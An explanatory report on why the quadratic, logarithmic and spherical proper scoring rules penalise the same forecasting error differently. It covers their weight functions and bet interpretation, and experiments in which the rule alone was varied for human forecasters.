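# Why different proper scoring rules produce different reported beliefs from the same agent

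## What a proper scoring rule promises

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a score. Weather services use scoring rules to grade forecasts, economists use them to pay people in experiments for their predictions, and machine learning researchers use them to train and test models. A scoring rule is proper if stating the probability you actually hold maximizes your expected score. Many formulas have this property. The same person can still give different probabilities under different proper rules, and so can a model trained on different ones, even though each rule rewards the same answer.

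A weather forecaster thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 70%. Her belief is p = 0.7, and the probability she announces is her report, r. Her employer sees r and will know by tomorrow evening whether it rained, but never sees p. The employer therefore needs a way to score r against the weather that gives the forecaster no reason to announce anything except p.

### Origins

The problem first came up in meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote that the grading of weather forecasts had been controversial for more than half a century. The forecasts that scored best on an arbitrary scale were often not the most useful, and a forecaster could find it easier to analyse the scale than the weather. Brier called this "hedging" or "playing the system". This report uses "hedging" in the narrower sense that is now more common, to mean reporting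 a probability closer to one half than one's belief.

Brier's remedy was to ask for probabilities and score them by squared error. For each category (rain, no rain), the score squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, and then adds the squares. Lower scores are better, since the score is a loss, and they range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete confidence in the wrong outcome. Brier gave an example of ten real forecasts with an average loss of 0.19, where it rained on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who couldn't tell the occasions apart could have done no better than to say 0.3 every time, for a loss of 0.42.

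The logarithmic rule goes back to a September 1951 lecture by the British statistician I. J. Good. The published version, *Rational Decisions* (1952, reprinted in 1992), suggests a method for encouraging people to make accurate probability estimates and connects it with information theory. According to Waghmare and Ziegel's *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), in 1956 John McCarthy gave the first clear statement of properness in its modern form.

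The spherical rule comes from psychology. Roby (1964), in *Belief States*, asked 24 college students to judge how many of the seven chips in an urn were blue. The students watched 20 draws, and after each one they spread 12 betting points over four possible answers. With plain bets, they would have done best by putting everything on the most likely answer. Roby instead divided each bet by the square root of the sum of the squared bets. For a spread of 6, 3, 2 and 1 points, the divisor is √50, or about 7.07, and the four possible payoffs are 0.85, 0.42, 0.28 and 0.14. Under this rule, the best strategy is to spread the points in proportion to the probabilities.

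In 1971 the statistician Leonard Savage described what all proper rules have in common and made them part of the foundations of subjective probability. Today the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open scores its users with Brier's rule, while Metaculus, a similar site, uses the logarithmic rule for much the same purpose.

### The three rules for a yes/no event

In the formulas, x is the reported probability of what actually happened, so x = r if it rains and x = 1 − r if it stays dry. A higher score is better in every row.

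| Rule | Score | Score on the common scale |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 1 − (1 − x)² | 1 − 4(1 − x)² |
| Logarithmic | ln x | 1 + log₂ x |
| Spherical | s = x / √(x² + (1 − x)²) | (√2·s − 1) / (√2 − 1) |

The quadratic rule is Brier's loss with the sign reversed, up to scale. The literature uses both signs. Waghmare and Ziegel observe that most recent work treats scores as penalties to minimise, while an influential earlier paper by Gneiting and Raftery treats them as rewards.

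### Why honesty pays under the quadratic rule

Under the quadratic rule the forecaster scores 1 − (1 − r)² if it rains and 1 − r² if it does not. With belief p, her expected score is

p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)(1 − r²) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

Only the last term depends on the report. It is zero when r = p and negative otherwise, so only the honest report achieves the highest expected score, which makes the rule strictly proper. (A rule that always gives a score of zero is proper but not strictly proper, since every report ties.) The expected score loss, (r − p)², is how much the forecaster loses on average by reporting r when she believes p.

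For the logarithmic rule, the expected score is p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r). Its slope, p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), is positive for reports below p and negative for reports above it, so the expected score is highest at r = p. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) explains the spherical rule geometrically. If the pairs (r, 1 − r) and (p, 1 − p) are drawn as arrows, the expected score is proportional to the cosine of the angle between them, so it is highest when they point the same way. Since the two numbers in each pair add up to 1, this happens only when r = p.

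The linear rule is not proper, because it can reward a forecaster for exaggerating her confidence. It scores a report by the probability it gave to what happened, so a reported chance of rain r scores r if it rains and 1 − r if it does not. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives the example of a forecaster who believes that sun has a chance of 70%, cloud 20% and rain 10%. Her expected score is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54 if she reports those numbers, but 0.7 if she claims to be certain of sun. For a yes/no event that she believes has probability p, the expected score from reporting r is (1 − p) + (2p − 1)r. This is a straight line in r, so the best report is 1 if p is above one half and 0 if p is below it. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, gives the same result for absolute error, which is the linear rule written as a loss.

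The two rules differ in what the forecaster stands to gain or lose by raising her report r a small step. Under the linear rule, she gains one step's worth if it rains and loses the same amount if it does not, whatever her current report. If the first step is worth taking, so are all the others. Under the quadratic rule, the gain is proportional to 1 − r and the loss to r, so each step is a slightly worse bet than the one before. The steps stop being worth taking exactly when r reaches p. Healy (2026), in *ExpEcon Methods*, shows that every proper rule must have this ratio of loss to gain, r to 1 − r. Proper rules can differ in the size of the bet at each report.

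Healy's lecture slides also derive Savage's result from ordinary bets. A person who chooses between $100 if it rains and $100 if it stays dry reveals whether they put the probability of rain above or below one half. If a third option pays $75 for certain, anyone who cares only about expected money will take it when their belief is between 0.25 and 0.75. Each further option divides the range more finely, until there is one bet for every possible report. On a graph of expected payoff against belief, each bet is a straight line, and the best available payoff at each belief is the upper edge of the lines. Savage's theorem is that a rule is strictly proper when this upper edge is a strictly convex curve and each report's line touches it at that report. For the linear rule, the upper edge is a V formed by the bets for 0 and 1 alone. The bets for the reports in between lie below it except at a belief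 of one half, where every bet has the same expected payoff.

Any strictly convex curve gives a strictly proper rule, so there are infinitely many such rules. They differ in where the curve bends most, which determines how heavily they penalise a small error near a given report and is described by the rule's weight function. *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals* (2021) notes that Savage intentionally excluded Good's well-known logarithmic rule because it can give a score of minus infinity. Later versions of the theorem include it.

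### A common scale

Multiplying all of a proper rule's scores by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, leaves the rule proper. The multiplier, or steepness, sets the size of the stakes. An agent who maximises expected score will ignore it, but people may not, so a fair comparison between rules has to fix it first. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, proposed giving every rule the same score for a statement of ignorance and the same score for full confidence in the outcome that occurs. Setting these scores at 0 and 1 gives the formulas in the right-hand column above. Other choices are possible, but the rules cannot be matched at their lowest scores, because the logarithmic rule has no lowest score.

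| Report r | Quadratic: happens | Quadratic: does not | Spherical: happens | Spherical: does not | Logarithmic: happens | Logarithmic: does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.64 | −0.96 | 0.72 | −1.07 | 0.49 | −0.74 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | −2.24 | 0.98 | −2.04 | 0.85 | −2.32 |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | −2.92 | 1.00 | −2.38 | 0.99 | −5.64 |

Using the quadratic columns, the forecaster with a belief of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.64 − 0.3 × 0.96 = 0.16 if she reports honestly. If she reports 0.9 instead, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.96 − 0.3 × 2.24 = 0, the same as for an uninformative report of 0.5.

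The three rules give fairly close scores for moderate reports, with the logarithmic rule penalizing a wrong report of 0.7 the least, but they diverge near certainty. A forecaster who wrongly reports 1 scores −3 under the quadratic rule and about −2.41 under the spherical. Under the logarithmic rule, the score drops by another point each time the probability given to the actual outcome halves, without limit. Bickel points out that on a single yes/no question all three rules still rank any group of forecasters in the same order, because each score rises with the probability given to the actual outcome.

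### What the promise assumes

The proof above covers an agent who maximises the expected score itself, which is the main condition set out in *A Penny for Your Thoughts* (Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele, 2014), a survey of methods for eliciting beliefs. Economists call such an agent risk neutral. Someone who dislikes risk may prefer a report that narrows the gap between the good score and the bad one, even if it lowers the expected score.

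The agent must also have a settled belief, a single number p that exists before anyone asks for it. Roby doubted this and allowed that perhaps nothing in a person's introspection corresponds to a division of belief into probabilities. If there is no such number, the rule has nothing to reveal, and the wording of the question or the layout of the payoffs may help create the answer.

The agent also has to understand the rule, or at least trust that honesty is the best policy under it. That is a lot to ask when the rule is a formula with squared terms. When the Weather Bureau tried Brier's score on rain forecasts for six-hour periods, there was some criticism at first, and Brier attributed much of it to people not understanding the method.

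The agent must also have no other stake in the event or the report. Schlag and colleagues assume that the outcome does not depend on what the subject says. A forecaster who can influence the outcome has a reason to make the forecast come true, and one whose superiors like confident answers has a reason to sound confident. A forecaster may also stand to gain or lose money depending on the weather. If the report cannot change the weather, a forecaster who only maximises expected score will still report p. A risk-averse forecaster, however, may use the score as insurance and overstate the chance of the outcome that would lose them money.

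Finally, the agent must be free to state any number. Roby's students had only 12 points to distribute, so the smallest nonzero probability they could express was one twelfth. Roby suspected that these coarse units were why they tended to overstate very low probabilities. Such limits can also make honest reports differ between rules. Suppose that a form accepts only tenths and that the agent's belief is 0.97. The best available report is 1.0 under the quadratic rule, because it is the nearest, but 0.9 under the logarithmic rule, because 1.0 carries a 3% chance of a score of minus infinity. More generally, Healy states that the quadratic rules are the only proper ones under which the nearest permitted number is always the best choice. Experimenters cannot impose an infinite loss, so they cut the logarithmic rule off at some lowest score, and Schlag and colleagues note that it is then no longer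 strictly proper.

Even when all these conditions hold, properness guarantees honesty, not accuracy. One test of accuracy is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains 70% of the time. Brier checked 85 rain forecasts this way and found that rain followed only about half of those that put its chance at 80% or more. An honest forecaster can be badly calibrated if her beliefs are too confident. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without reporting her beliefs, by announcing the long-run frequency of rain every day, but such forecasts are of very little use.

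### Three ways in which reports can differ

An agent whose reports differ between two proper rules may hold the same belief under both but adjust its reports differently. For example, a forecaster might believe the probability is 0.7 but report 0.65 under one rule and 0.6 under the other, because the second penalizes a wrong answer more heavily. Her reports are not honest in the sense that they differ from her belief, though they may be a sensible response to the stakes.

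The rule may also change the belief itself. Before she answers, a forecaster can check one more weather model or go home early, and her choice may depend on how much a better forecast would add to her score. Schlag and colleagues treat the strength of the incentive as a criterion for choosing among proper rules because subjects can put in effort to avoid mistakes or gather information. Neyman makes the related point that the logarithmic rule gives an expert good reason to think carefully before assigning a very low probability to anything. Two forecasters who start from the same evidence under different rules may therefore end up with beliefs of 0.7 and 0.8 and report them honestly.

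An observer sees only r, and so can't tell these two cases apart. Roby could calculate from the draws what a perfect reasoner would believe. On the second of five urns, all 24 students reported more certainty than this standard justified for at least half of the draws, but on the fourth urn only 9 did. The scores don't show whether the students held overconfident beliefs at first and then lost them, or bet more boldly than they believed.

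With a trained model, the difference can arise in a third way, because the scoring rule helps produce the predictor. Training adjusts the model to improve its average score on a set of examples. Waghmare and Ziegel explain that every strictly proper rule singles out the true distribution when the data are unlimited and the model can represent that distribution. On a finite sample, the rules have different inductive biases, meaning they favour different solutions among those that fit the data about equally well. They can also rank two imperfect forecasters differently, however much data there is. Two copies of a model trained on the same examples, one with the quadratic rule and one with the logarithmic rule, may therefore give probabilities of 0.7 and 0.8 for the same case. This is not dishonesty either, because if the output is simply the probability that training produced, the model has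 no earlier belief to misstate.

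## How the three rules punish the same error differently

A forecaster who believes that rain has a 90% chance gets her best expected score by reporting 0.9 under all three rules. If we plot her expected score against every report she could make, the curve peaks at 0.9 because the rules are proper. Properness does not determine how steeply the curve drops from that peak, or whether it drops faster on one side than on the other. The same mistaken report can therefore lower her expected score a lot under one rule and very little under another.

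### The weight function

Let S₁(r) be the score for a report r if it rains, and S₀(r) the score if it stays dry. With belief p, the expected score is pS₁(r) + (1 − p)S₀(r). If the rule is smooth, a peak at r = p means that the slope is zero there:

p S₁′(p) + (1 − p) S₀′(p) = 0.

A proper rule has to satisfy this for every belief. It follows that S₁′(r)/(1 − r) and −S₀′(r)/r are the same number at every r. That number is the rule's weight, w(r), and so

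S₁′(r) = (1 − r) w(r) and S₀′(r) = −r w(r).

This is the ratio of loss to gain that Healy derived, r to 1 − r, with w(r) as the size of the bet. A forecaster with belief p who raises her report r slightly expects to gain (p − r)w(r) per unit of increase. If w is positive, she expects to gain by raising a report that is below p and to lose by raising one that is above it, so any positive weight function gives a strictly proper rule. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, trace a version of this result to a 1966 paper by Shuford, Albert and Massengill.

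The weight w(r) is also the rate at which S₁ − S₀ increases with the report r, since (1 − r)w(r) + r·w(r) = w(r). This difference is the slope of the curve in Savage's theorem that plots the expected score of an honest report against the agent's belief. So w is the curve's second derivative and measures how sharply the curve bends.

| Rule | w(r) on the common scale | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 | r = 0.99 |
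|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Logarithmic | 1.44 / (r(1 − r)) | 5.8 | 6.9 | 16.0 | 145.7 |
| Spherical | 3.41 / (r² + (1 − r)²)^(3/2) | 9.7 | 7.7 | 4.6 | 3.5 |

The weights are symmetric, so each has the same value at 0.01 as at 0.99. Published weights often differ from these by a constant factor. For example, *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) gives the quadratic weight as 2, and the common scale multiplies the squared error by 4.

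None of the three rules is the strictest everywhere. On the common scale, the scores for a report of one half and a correct report of 1 differ by exactly one point under each rule, so a rule with less weight near one half must have more weight further out. The logarithmic weight is below the quadratic weight for reports between about 0.24 and 0.76, and above it elsewhere. The spherical weight is above the quadratic weight between about 0.32 and 0.68, and below it elsewhere.

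For a small error, the expected score loss is roughly ½w(p)(r − p)². A forecaster who believes 0.5 and reports 0.51 loses least under the logarithmic rule and most under the spherical rule. At a belief of 0.99 the order reverses, and a very small error lowers the expected score about 41 times as much under the logarithmic rule as under the spherical rule.

### A proper rule as a collection of bets

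The weights have a more concrete meaning in terms of bets. Suppose a contract pays 1 if it rains and nothing otherwise. Someone who buys it at price t gains 1 − t if it rains and loses t if it does not. If she believes the probability of rain is p, the contract is worth p to her, so her expected profit is p − t. She should buy at any price below p and refuse at any price above it.

Now suppose the forecaster's employer offers contracts at every price between 0 and 1, with w(t) setting how many are available around price t. The employer treats her report as an instruction. If she reports r above one half, she buys all the contracts priced between 0.5 and r. If she reports r below one half, she sells all those priced between r and 0.5. Her total profit is then

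S₁(r) = ∫ (1 − t) w(t) dt if it rains, and S₀(r) = −∫ t w(t) dt if it does not,

with both integrals running from 0.5 to r. These are exactly the scores on the common scale. Under the quadratic rule, for instance, a report of 0.9 buys 8 × 0.4 = 3.2 contracts at an average price of 0.7. They earn 3.2 × 0.3 = 0.96 if it rains and lose 3.2 × 0.7 = 2.24 if it stays dry.

Mark Schervish gave the theorem its most general form in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989). As Buja and colleagues restate it, essentially every proper rule for a yes/no event is a collection of bets like this, including rules whose scores jump. The rule is strictly proper if every interval of prices contains some weight. If an interval has no weight, all the reports inside it lead to the same trades and get the same scores.

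*Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, describes how Bruno de Finetti had earlier treated a person's probability as the price at which they would either buy or sell such a contract. An opponent then decides which side of the trade to take and how large to make it, so de Finetti worried that people might choose their prices based partly on what they expected the opponent to do. Squared-error scoring removes this problem because it involves no opponent.

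Many everyday decisions are bets of this kind. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein 2017) gives the example of Alice, who is deciding whether to take an umbrella. If she takes it, her utility is −1 in rain and −2 in dry weather. If she leaves it, her utility is −4 in rain and 0 in dry weather. Taking it is better by 3 if it rains and worse by 2 if it doesn't, so she should take it when her probability of rain is above 2/5. Taking the umbrella is therefore equivalent to buying five contracts on rain at a price of 0.4 each. She should make the same decision whether her probability is 0.45 or 0.95, but the difference could matter for a decision with a higher threshold.

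If Alice doesn't yet know which decisions she will face, she can judge a probability by how well she expects to do when she acts on it. Levinstein shows that this way of judging is a proper scoring rule. Its weight at t is the probability density of facing a decision with threshold t, multiplied by the average stakes of such decisions. The quadratic rule fits someone who will be offered a bet of fixed size at a price drawn uniformly at random. The spherical rule gives more weight to decisions that depend on whether the event is more likely than not, such as whether to cancel a picnic.

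The logarithmic rule gives more weight to decisions with thresholds near 0 and 1. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that it spreads its weight evenly over the log-odds, ln(t/(1 − t)). As a result, there are as many contracts priced between 0.9 and 0.99 as between 0.5 and about 0.917. Levinstein's example of a decision near the extremes is house insurance. A 1% chance of a fire justifies paying a good deal more for cover than a 0.01% chance. But the difference between one in a million and one in ten million has almost no practical effect, so the logarithmic weights are only partly right even for insurance.

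Choosing a weight function therefore means choosing which decisions matter, a point that also applies to choosing a reward for honest uncertainty. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) uses the collection of bets to estimate a classifier's average score without seeing its probabilities. Each query reveals only whether the hidden probability is at least some threshold t, which is enough to settle the bet at price t.

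### Two errors of the same size

Suppose the forecaster believes 0.9 but reports 0.99. She now buys contracts priced between 0.9 and 0.99, and expects to lose t − 0.9 on each. If she reports 0.81 instead, she misses contracts on which she expected to gain 0.9 − t. In both cases, the expected score loss is

∫ |t − p| w(t) dt

over the prices between her belief and her report. For the three rules on the common scale, this gives:

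| Rule | Expected score loss | Belief 0.9, report 0.99 | Belief 0.9, report 0.81 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 4(r − p)² | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| Logarithmic | p log₂(p/r) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − r)) | 0.208 | 0.044 |
| Spherical | 3.41 √(p² + (1 − p)²) (1 − cos θ) | 0.016 | 0.022 |

In the spherical formula, θ is the angle between the arrows (p, 1 − p) and (r, 1 − r). The logarithmic formula is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure in information theory of how far one probability distribution is from another, expressed here in bits. Swapping p and r usually changes the result, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

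The two reports are equally far from her belief, and the quadratic rule penalizes them equally. The logarithmic rule penalizes the overconfident report almost five times as much as the cautious one, while the spherical rule penalizes it about 30% less than the cautious one.

The weights explain the difference. Under the logarithmic rule, w rises from 9.4 at 0.81 to 16 at 0.9 and 146 at 0.99, so the overconfident forecaster's bad trades far outnumber the good trades the cautious forecaster misses. The spherical weight falls over the same range, from 5.9 to 4.6 to 3.5. Reporting 0.99 instead of 0.9 raises a forecaster's logarithmic score by 0.14 if it rains and lowers it by 3.32 if it doesn't. The same change raises her spherical score by 0.02 or lowers it by 0.34.

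Machete (2012) proved in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* that this pattern is general. Suppose an event's true probability is above one half, and two forecasts miss it by the same amount in opposite directions. The logarithmic rule gives a better expected score to the forecast closer to one half, the spherical rule favors the one closer to certainty, and the quadratic rule scores both the same. If the true probability is exactly one half, all three rules treat the two errors alike.

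Under the logarithmic rule, a cautious forecast can have a better expected score than a more accurate one. If the true probability is 0.9, a forecast of 0.96 is off by 0.06 and has an expected score loss of 0.048, while a forecast of 0.81 is off by 0.09 but has an expected loss of only 0.044. Machete proved that such cases always exist, although a sufficiently small error towards certainty still scores better than a given error towards one half.

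Based on these results, Machete recommends the spherical rule for inflation forecasts, because shoppers may panic and rush to spend if a forecaster overstates the chance of extreme inflation. For drought forecasts, Machete recommends the logarithmic rule, because water companies may fail to save enough water if a forecaster understates the chance of a drought. In both examples, the forecaster is honest but mistaken. The rule affects which mistaken forecaster scores better, but it doesn't encourage anyone to misreport.

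These results depend on measuring the two errors in probability points. If we measure them in log-odds instead, the result for the logarithmic rule reverses. A belief of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. Doubling the odds gives an overconfident report of about 0.947, with an expected score loss of 0.026, while halving them gives an underconfident report of about 0.818, with a larger loss of 0.038. The logarithmic rule therefore penalizes underconfidence less than overconfidence when the errors are equal in probability, but not under every reasonable measure of equal error.

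The same issue arises with forecasts of a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature. In *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025) compared forecasts whose spread was too wide or too narrow by the same factor. They found that the quadratic rule always gives the wide forecast a better expected score, while the spherical rule scores the two equally. The logarithmic rule gives the wide forecast a better expected score for a normal distribution, but the narrow one a better score for some other distributions. Machete had also studied forecasts of a quantity, adding an error to the true density in one case and subtracting it in the other. He again found that the quadratic rule scores the two equally, while the spherical rule gives the less uncertain forecast a better score. These findings are compatible because the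 two studies compared different pairs of errors.

### What the unlimited penalty adds

The logarithmic rule differs most from the other two near certainty. If the forecaster believes 0.9 and reports 1, her expected score loss is 0.04 under the quadratic rule, 0.019 under the spherical rule, and infinite under the logarithmic rule. The logarithmic loss is 0.53 at a report of 0.999 and 0.86 at 0.9999, and each further nine adds about a third of a point. The number of contracts available near a price of 1 is limited under the quadratic and spherical rules, but under the logarithmic rule it grows without bound as the price approaches 1.

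*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) describes the choice of rule as a value judgment about how different two probabilities are. Someone who uses the logarithmic rule treats 0.01 and 0.001 as quite different, while someone who uses the quadratic rule treats them as nearly the same. On the common scale, a forecaster who believes 0.01 and reports 0.001 loses 0.020 in expected score under the logarithmic rule, 0.0003 under the quadratic and 0.0001 under the spherical.

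These differences can change how forecasters rank when scores are averaged over several questions, although the three rules rank them identically on a single yes/no question. In *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, Merkle and Steyvers compared ten people who forecast the same 21 world events. One came third under the quadratic rule but last under the logarithmic rule. This person tended to give extreme probabilities, and the logarithmic rule penalized the wrong ones heavily. Across all ten, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.15.

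That group is small, and its members were selected because they had answered the same questions. Merkle and Steyvers also note that earlier studies of the popular rules often found that the choice of rule made little difference to the rankings. Their comparison does not test whether people would report different probabilities under different rules, since they applied both rules to the same forecasts.

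Researchers disagree about whether the unlimited penalty is a good thing. Merkle and Steyvers cite one who counts it as an advantage because it matches the preferences of a gambler whose utility is the logarithm of wealth, for whom losing everything is infinitely bad. The economist Reinhard Selten saw it as a defect because a single wrong report of 0 or 1 permanently ruins a forecaster's average. Machete answers this kind of criticism by arguing that nobody should assign a probability of zero to something that could happen.

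### Why the shape does not move an ideal agent

The differences between the rules don't affect the report of an agent who maximizes expected score. The weight changes how steeply the expected score falls on either side of the agent's belief p, but the peak stays at p. The agent therefore reports p under every strictly proper rule and loses no expected score.

An agent who is unsure of its own probability should not lower its report to play safe under the logarithmic rule, even though the rule can penalize overconfidence much more than underconfidence. Suppose a forecaster trusts two weather models equally, and one puts the chance of rain at 0.8 and the other at 1. A report of 0.9 is overconfident if the first model is right. But the expected score of any fixed report is linear in the chance of rain, so only the average chance matters, and she should report 0.9. That number already includes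 her uncertainty about the models, so lowering it would count the uncertainty twice.

Buchweitz and colleagues write that properness formally guarantees honesty only when the forecaster knows the true distribution for certain. But for a single yes/no event, properness also guarantees honesty if she can average her uncertainty into one probability and cares only about the expected score.

Savage concluded that any reason for choosing one proper rule over another has to come from the ways real people fall short of the ideal, and Machete starts from this remark. People may, for example, care about something besides the expected score. A forecaster who believes 0.9 but would feel more comfortable saying 0.85 loses 0.016 in expected score under the logarithmic rule, 0.010 under the quadratic and 0.006 under the spherical. Even a mild dislike of large losses could outweigh reductions this small.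 A fitted model can also fall short by being too simple to match the true probabilities everywhere. It will then have errors somewhere, and the rule's weights determine where those errors lower the score least.

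## Experiments that changed only the rule for human forecasters

An ideal agent gives the same report under every strictly proper rule. Experimenters can test whether people do too by asking similar groups to forecast the same events, paying each group under a different rule and comparing the reports. Few researchers have done this. Schlag and colleagues tabulate 23 experiments on ways of eliciting beliefs, and only three of them compare any two of the logarithmic, quadratic and spherical rules. People gave more cautious reports under the logarithmic rule than under the quadratic rule in one experiment and bolder reports in another. In the third, the choice of rule made no significant difference.

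### Forecasting moves in a matching game

The cautious reports come from Palfrey and Wang's *On eliciting beliefs in strategic games* (2009), in which 48 Princeton students forecast other people's moves in a two-player game. Each player chooses Green or Red. One earns more when the colours match and the other when they differ, so each tries to be unpredictable. In equilibrium, both choose Green 40% of the time.

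The students first played ten rounds themselves. Then they watched a replay of seven pairs of players from an earlier experiment by Nyarko and Schotter. For each pair, they saw the first five rounds and then forecast one player's move in each of the next five, for a total of 35 events. They learned the actual move after each forecast. The students could not influence the moves, which affected their earnings only through their forecast scores.

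Palfrey and Wang paid 16 students under each of three rules: the logarithmic, the quadratic and the improper linear rule. To avoid the logarithmic rule's infinite penalty, they allowed only whole percentages from 10 to 90, and they applied the same limits to the other two rules. Their formulas give these scores, which they converted to dollars:

| Report | Logarithmic: happens | Logarithmic: does not | Quadratic: happens | Quadratic: does not | Linear: happens | Linear: does not |
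|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 90% | 0.95 | −0.04 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Of the two proper rules, the logarithmic was about 25% steeper than the quadratic. On the common scale, a correct report of 100% would earn 0.31 more than a report of 50% under the logarithmic rule and 0.25 more under the quadratic.

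The reports differed a good deal:

| | Logarithmic | Quadratic | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance from 50%, in points | 10.2 | 16.4 | 19.4 |
| Standard error of that mean | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Share of reports at 10% or 90% | 2.5% | 19.6% | 33.2% |
| Calibration slope | 0.31 | 0.30 | −0.17 |
| Standard error of the slope | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.11 |

Under the linear rule, which rewards exaggeration, the students exaggerated less than the theory predicts. Anyone who thought one colour even slightly more likely should have reported the highest or lowest probability allowed, but only a third of the reports were at those limits. About 30% were at exactly 50%, and the rest lay between 50% and a limit.

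Inexperience may be part of the reason. In *Subjective Probabilities and Scoring Rules*, Nelson and Bessler (1989) kept only subjects whose choices showed linear utility over the range of rewards, meaning that they cared only about expected money. These subjects then made forecasts under an improper rule. Over many periods they behaved as the theory predicts, but Nelson and Bessler warn that inexperienced subjects may miss the best strategy in early periods. According to Palfrey and Wang, the experiment also found more extreme reports under the linear rule than under the quadratic rule.

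The difference between the two proper rules is harder to explain. The quadratic group's reports were on average 1.6 times as far from 50% as the logarithmic group's. A larger share of the quadratic group's reports lay beyond any given distance from 50%, not just at the limits, apart from an insignificant difference at 50% itself. About 30% of reports in each of the three groups were exactly 50%. The rest were on average roughly 15 points from 50% under the logarithmic rule, 23 under the quadratic and 28 under the linear.

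### Did either group forecast better?

The calibration slope measures how much more often Green came up as the forecast of Green rose. A slope of 1, with no constant error, means perfect calibration, and a slope of 0 means the forecasts were uninformative. Under both proper rules, Green came up about 3 more times in every 100 moves when the forecast was 10 points higher. Both slopes were significantly above zero, though the logarithmic group's was significant only at the 10% level. The slope under the linear rule was slightly negative.

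Students' reports under both proper rules contained some information but also showed a lot of overconfidence. When students in the quadratic group reported 10% or 90%, the colour they favoured came up about 59% of the time, compared with only 43% in the linear group. The logarithmic group made just 14 such reports, and the favoured colour came up in half of them.

Palfrey and Wang found that neither proper rule produced more accurate or better calibrated forecasts than the other, but this doesn't settle whether the logarithmic group was hedging. If both groups held the same beliefs and the logarithmic group moved every report 38% closer to one half, its slope would be about 0.48 instead of 0.30, because the same beliefs would be reported over a narrower range. The estimated slope was 0.31, with a standard error of 0.22, so the data are compatible both with this kind of hedging and with the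 logarithmic group having held weaker beliefs from the start.

### How firm is the difference?

If we treat the groups as independent samples, the 6.2-point gap between the two proper rules is about 2.4 times its standard error, which would be unlikely to arise by chance. The 3.0-point gap between the quadratic and linear rules is less than one standard error. The evidence that the linear group gave more extreme reports than the quadratic group therefore comes from the shape of the distributions, especially the linear group's larger share of reports at the limits.

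The students could influence one another, however. They worked in groups of four, and after each forecast they saw the other three members' numbers and could revise their own. Palfrey and Wang compared the rules using the forecasts made before revision, but from the second event on, the students had already seen how boldly the others in their group forecast. Each rule had only four groups, so one confident student could have influenced a quarter of the reports under that rule. Students under the logarithmic rule also revised more often, changing 57% of their forecasts after seeing the others', compared with 37% under the quadratic rule and 32% under the linear rule.

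Another reason for caution comes from further sessions that Palfrey and Wang ran under the quadratic rule, in which students could report anything from 0 to 100%. The mean distance of reports from 50% rose from 16.4 to 23.8 points, close to the 24.0 points for the players in the original experiment, who had also forecast under a quadratic rule without limits. Palfrey and Wang say theory predicts this rise, since anyone who wanted to go beyond 90% now could.

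The average rose by 7.3 points, however, which is more than theory predicts. With the limits in place, 19.6% of reports were at 10% or 90%. Removing the limits could move each of these outward by at most 10 points, which would raise the average by no more than 2 points. Either the new students were bolder than the old ones, or the limits had also affected reports well inside them, perhaps by making 80% look like an extreme answer. In both cases, two groups under the same quadratic rule differed by more than the quadratic and logarithmic groups did. Palfrey and Wang considered it implausible that differences between the subjects explained their main result, but this comparison makes that explanation harder to dismiss.

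The researchers left the cause open. They thought risk aversion was an unlikely explanation because a standard model of it predicts almost the same distortion under both rules. Fear of losing money could explain why the logarithmic group avoided the limits. Under that rule, a wrong report of 90% scored −0.04, while a wrong report of 89% earned slightly more than zero, and neither of the other rules could produce a loss. But this fear can't explain why the logarithmic group was also more cautious at 60% or 70%, where its scores were always positive.

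### Known probabilities and steeper payoffs

Jensen and Peterson's *Psychological Effects of Proper Scoring Rules* (1973) reported a different result. Jensen and Peterson tested the logarithmic, quadratic and spherical rules and two rescaled versions of each. They told their subjects the probabilities of the events, so instead of asking for probabilities, they had the subjects choose from a list of bets, one for each possible report.

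In Schlag and colleagues' summary, reports did not differ significantly between the three rules, but steeper payoffs made reports more conservative. Bickel gives the same account and adds that steeper payoffs tended to lower the probability subjects assigned to the most likely statement. Versions that could produce both gains and losses led subjects to use suboptimal strategies.

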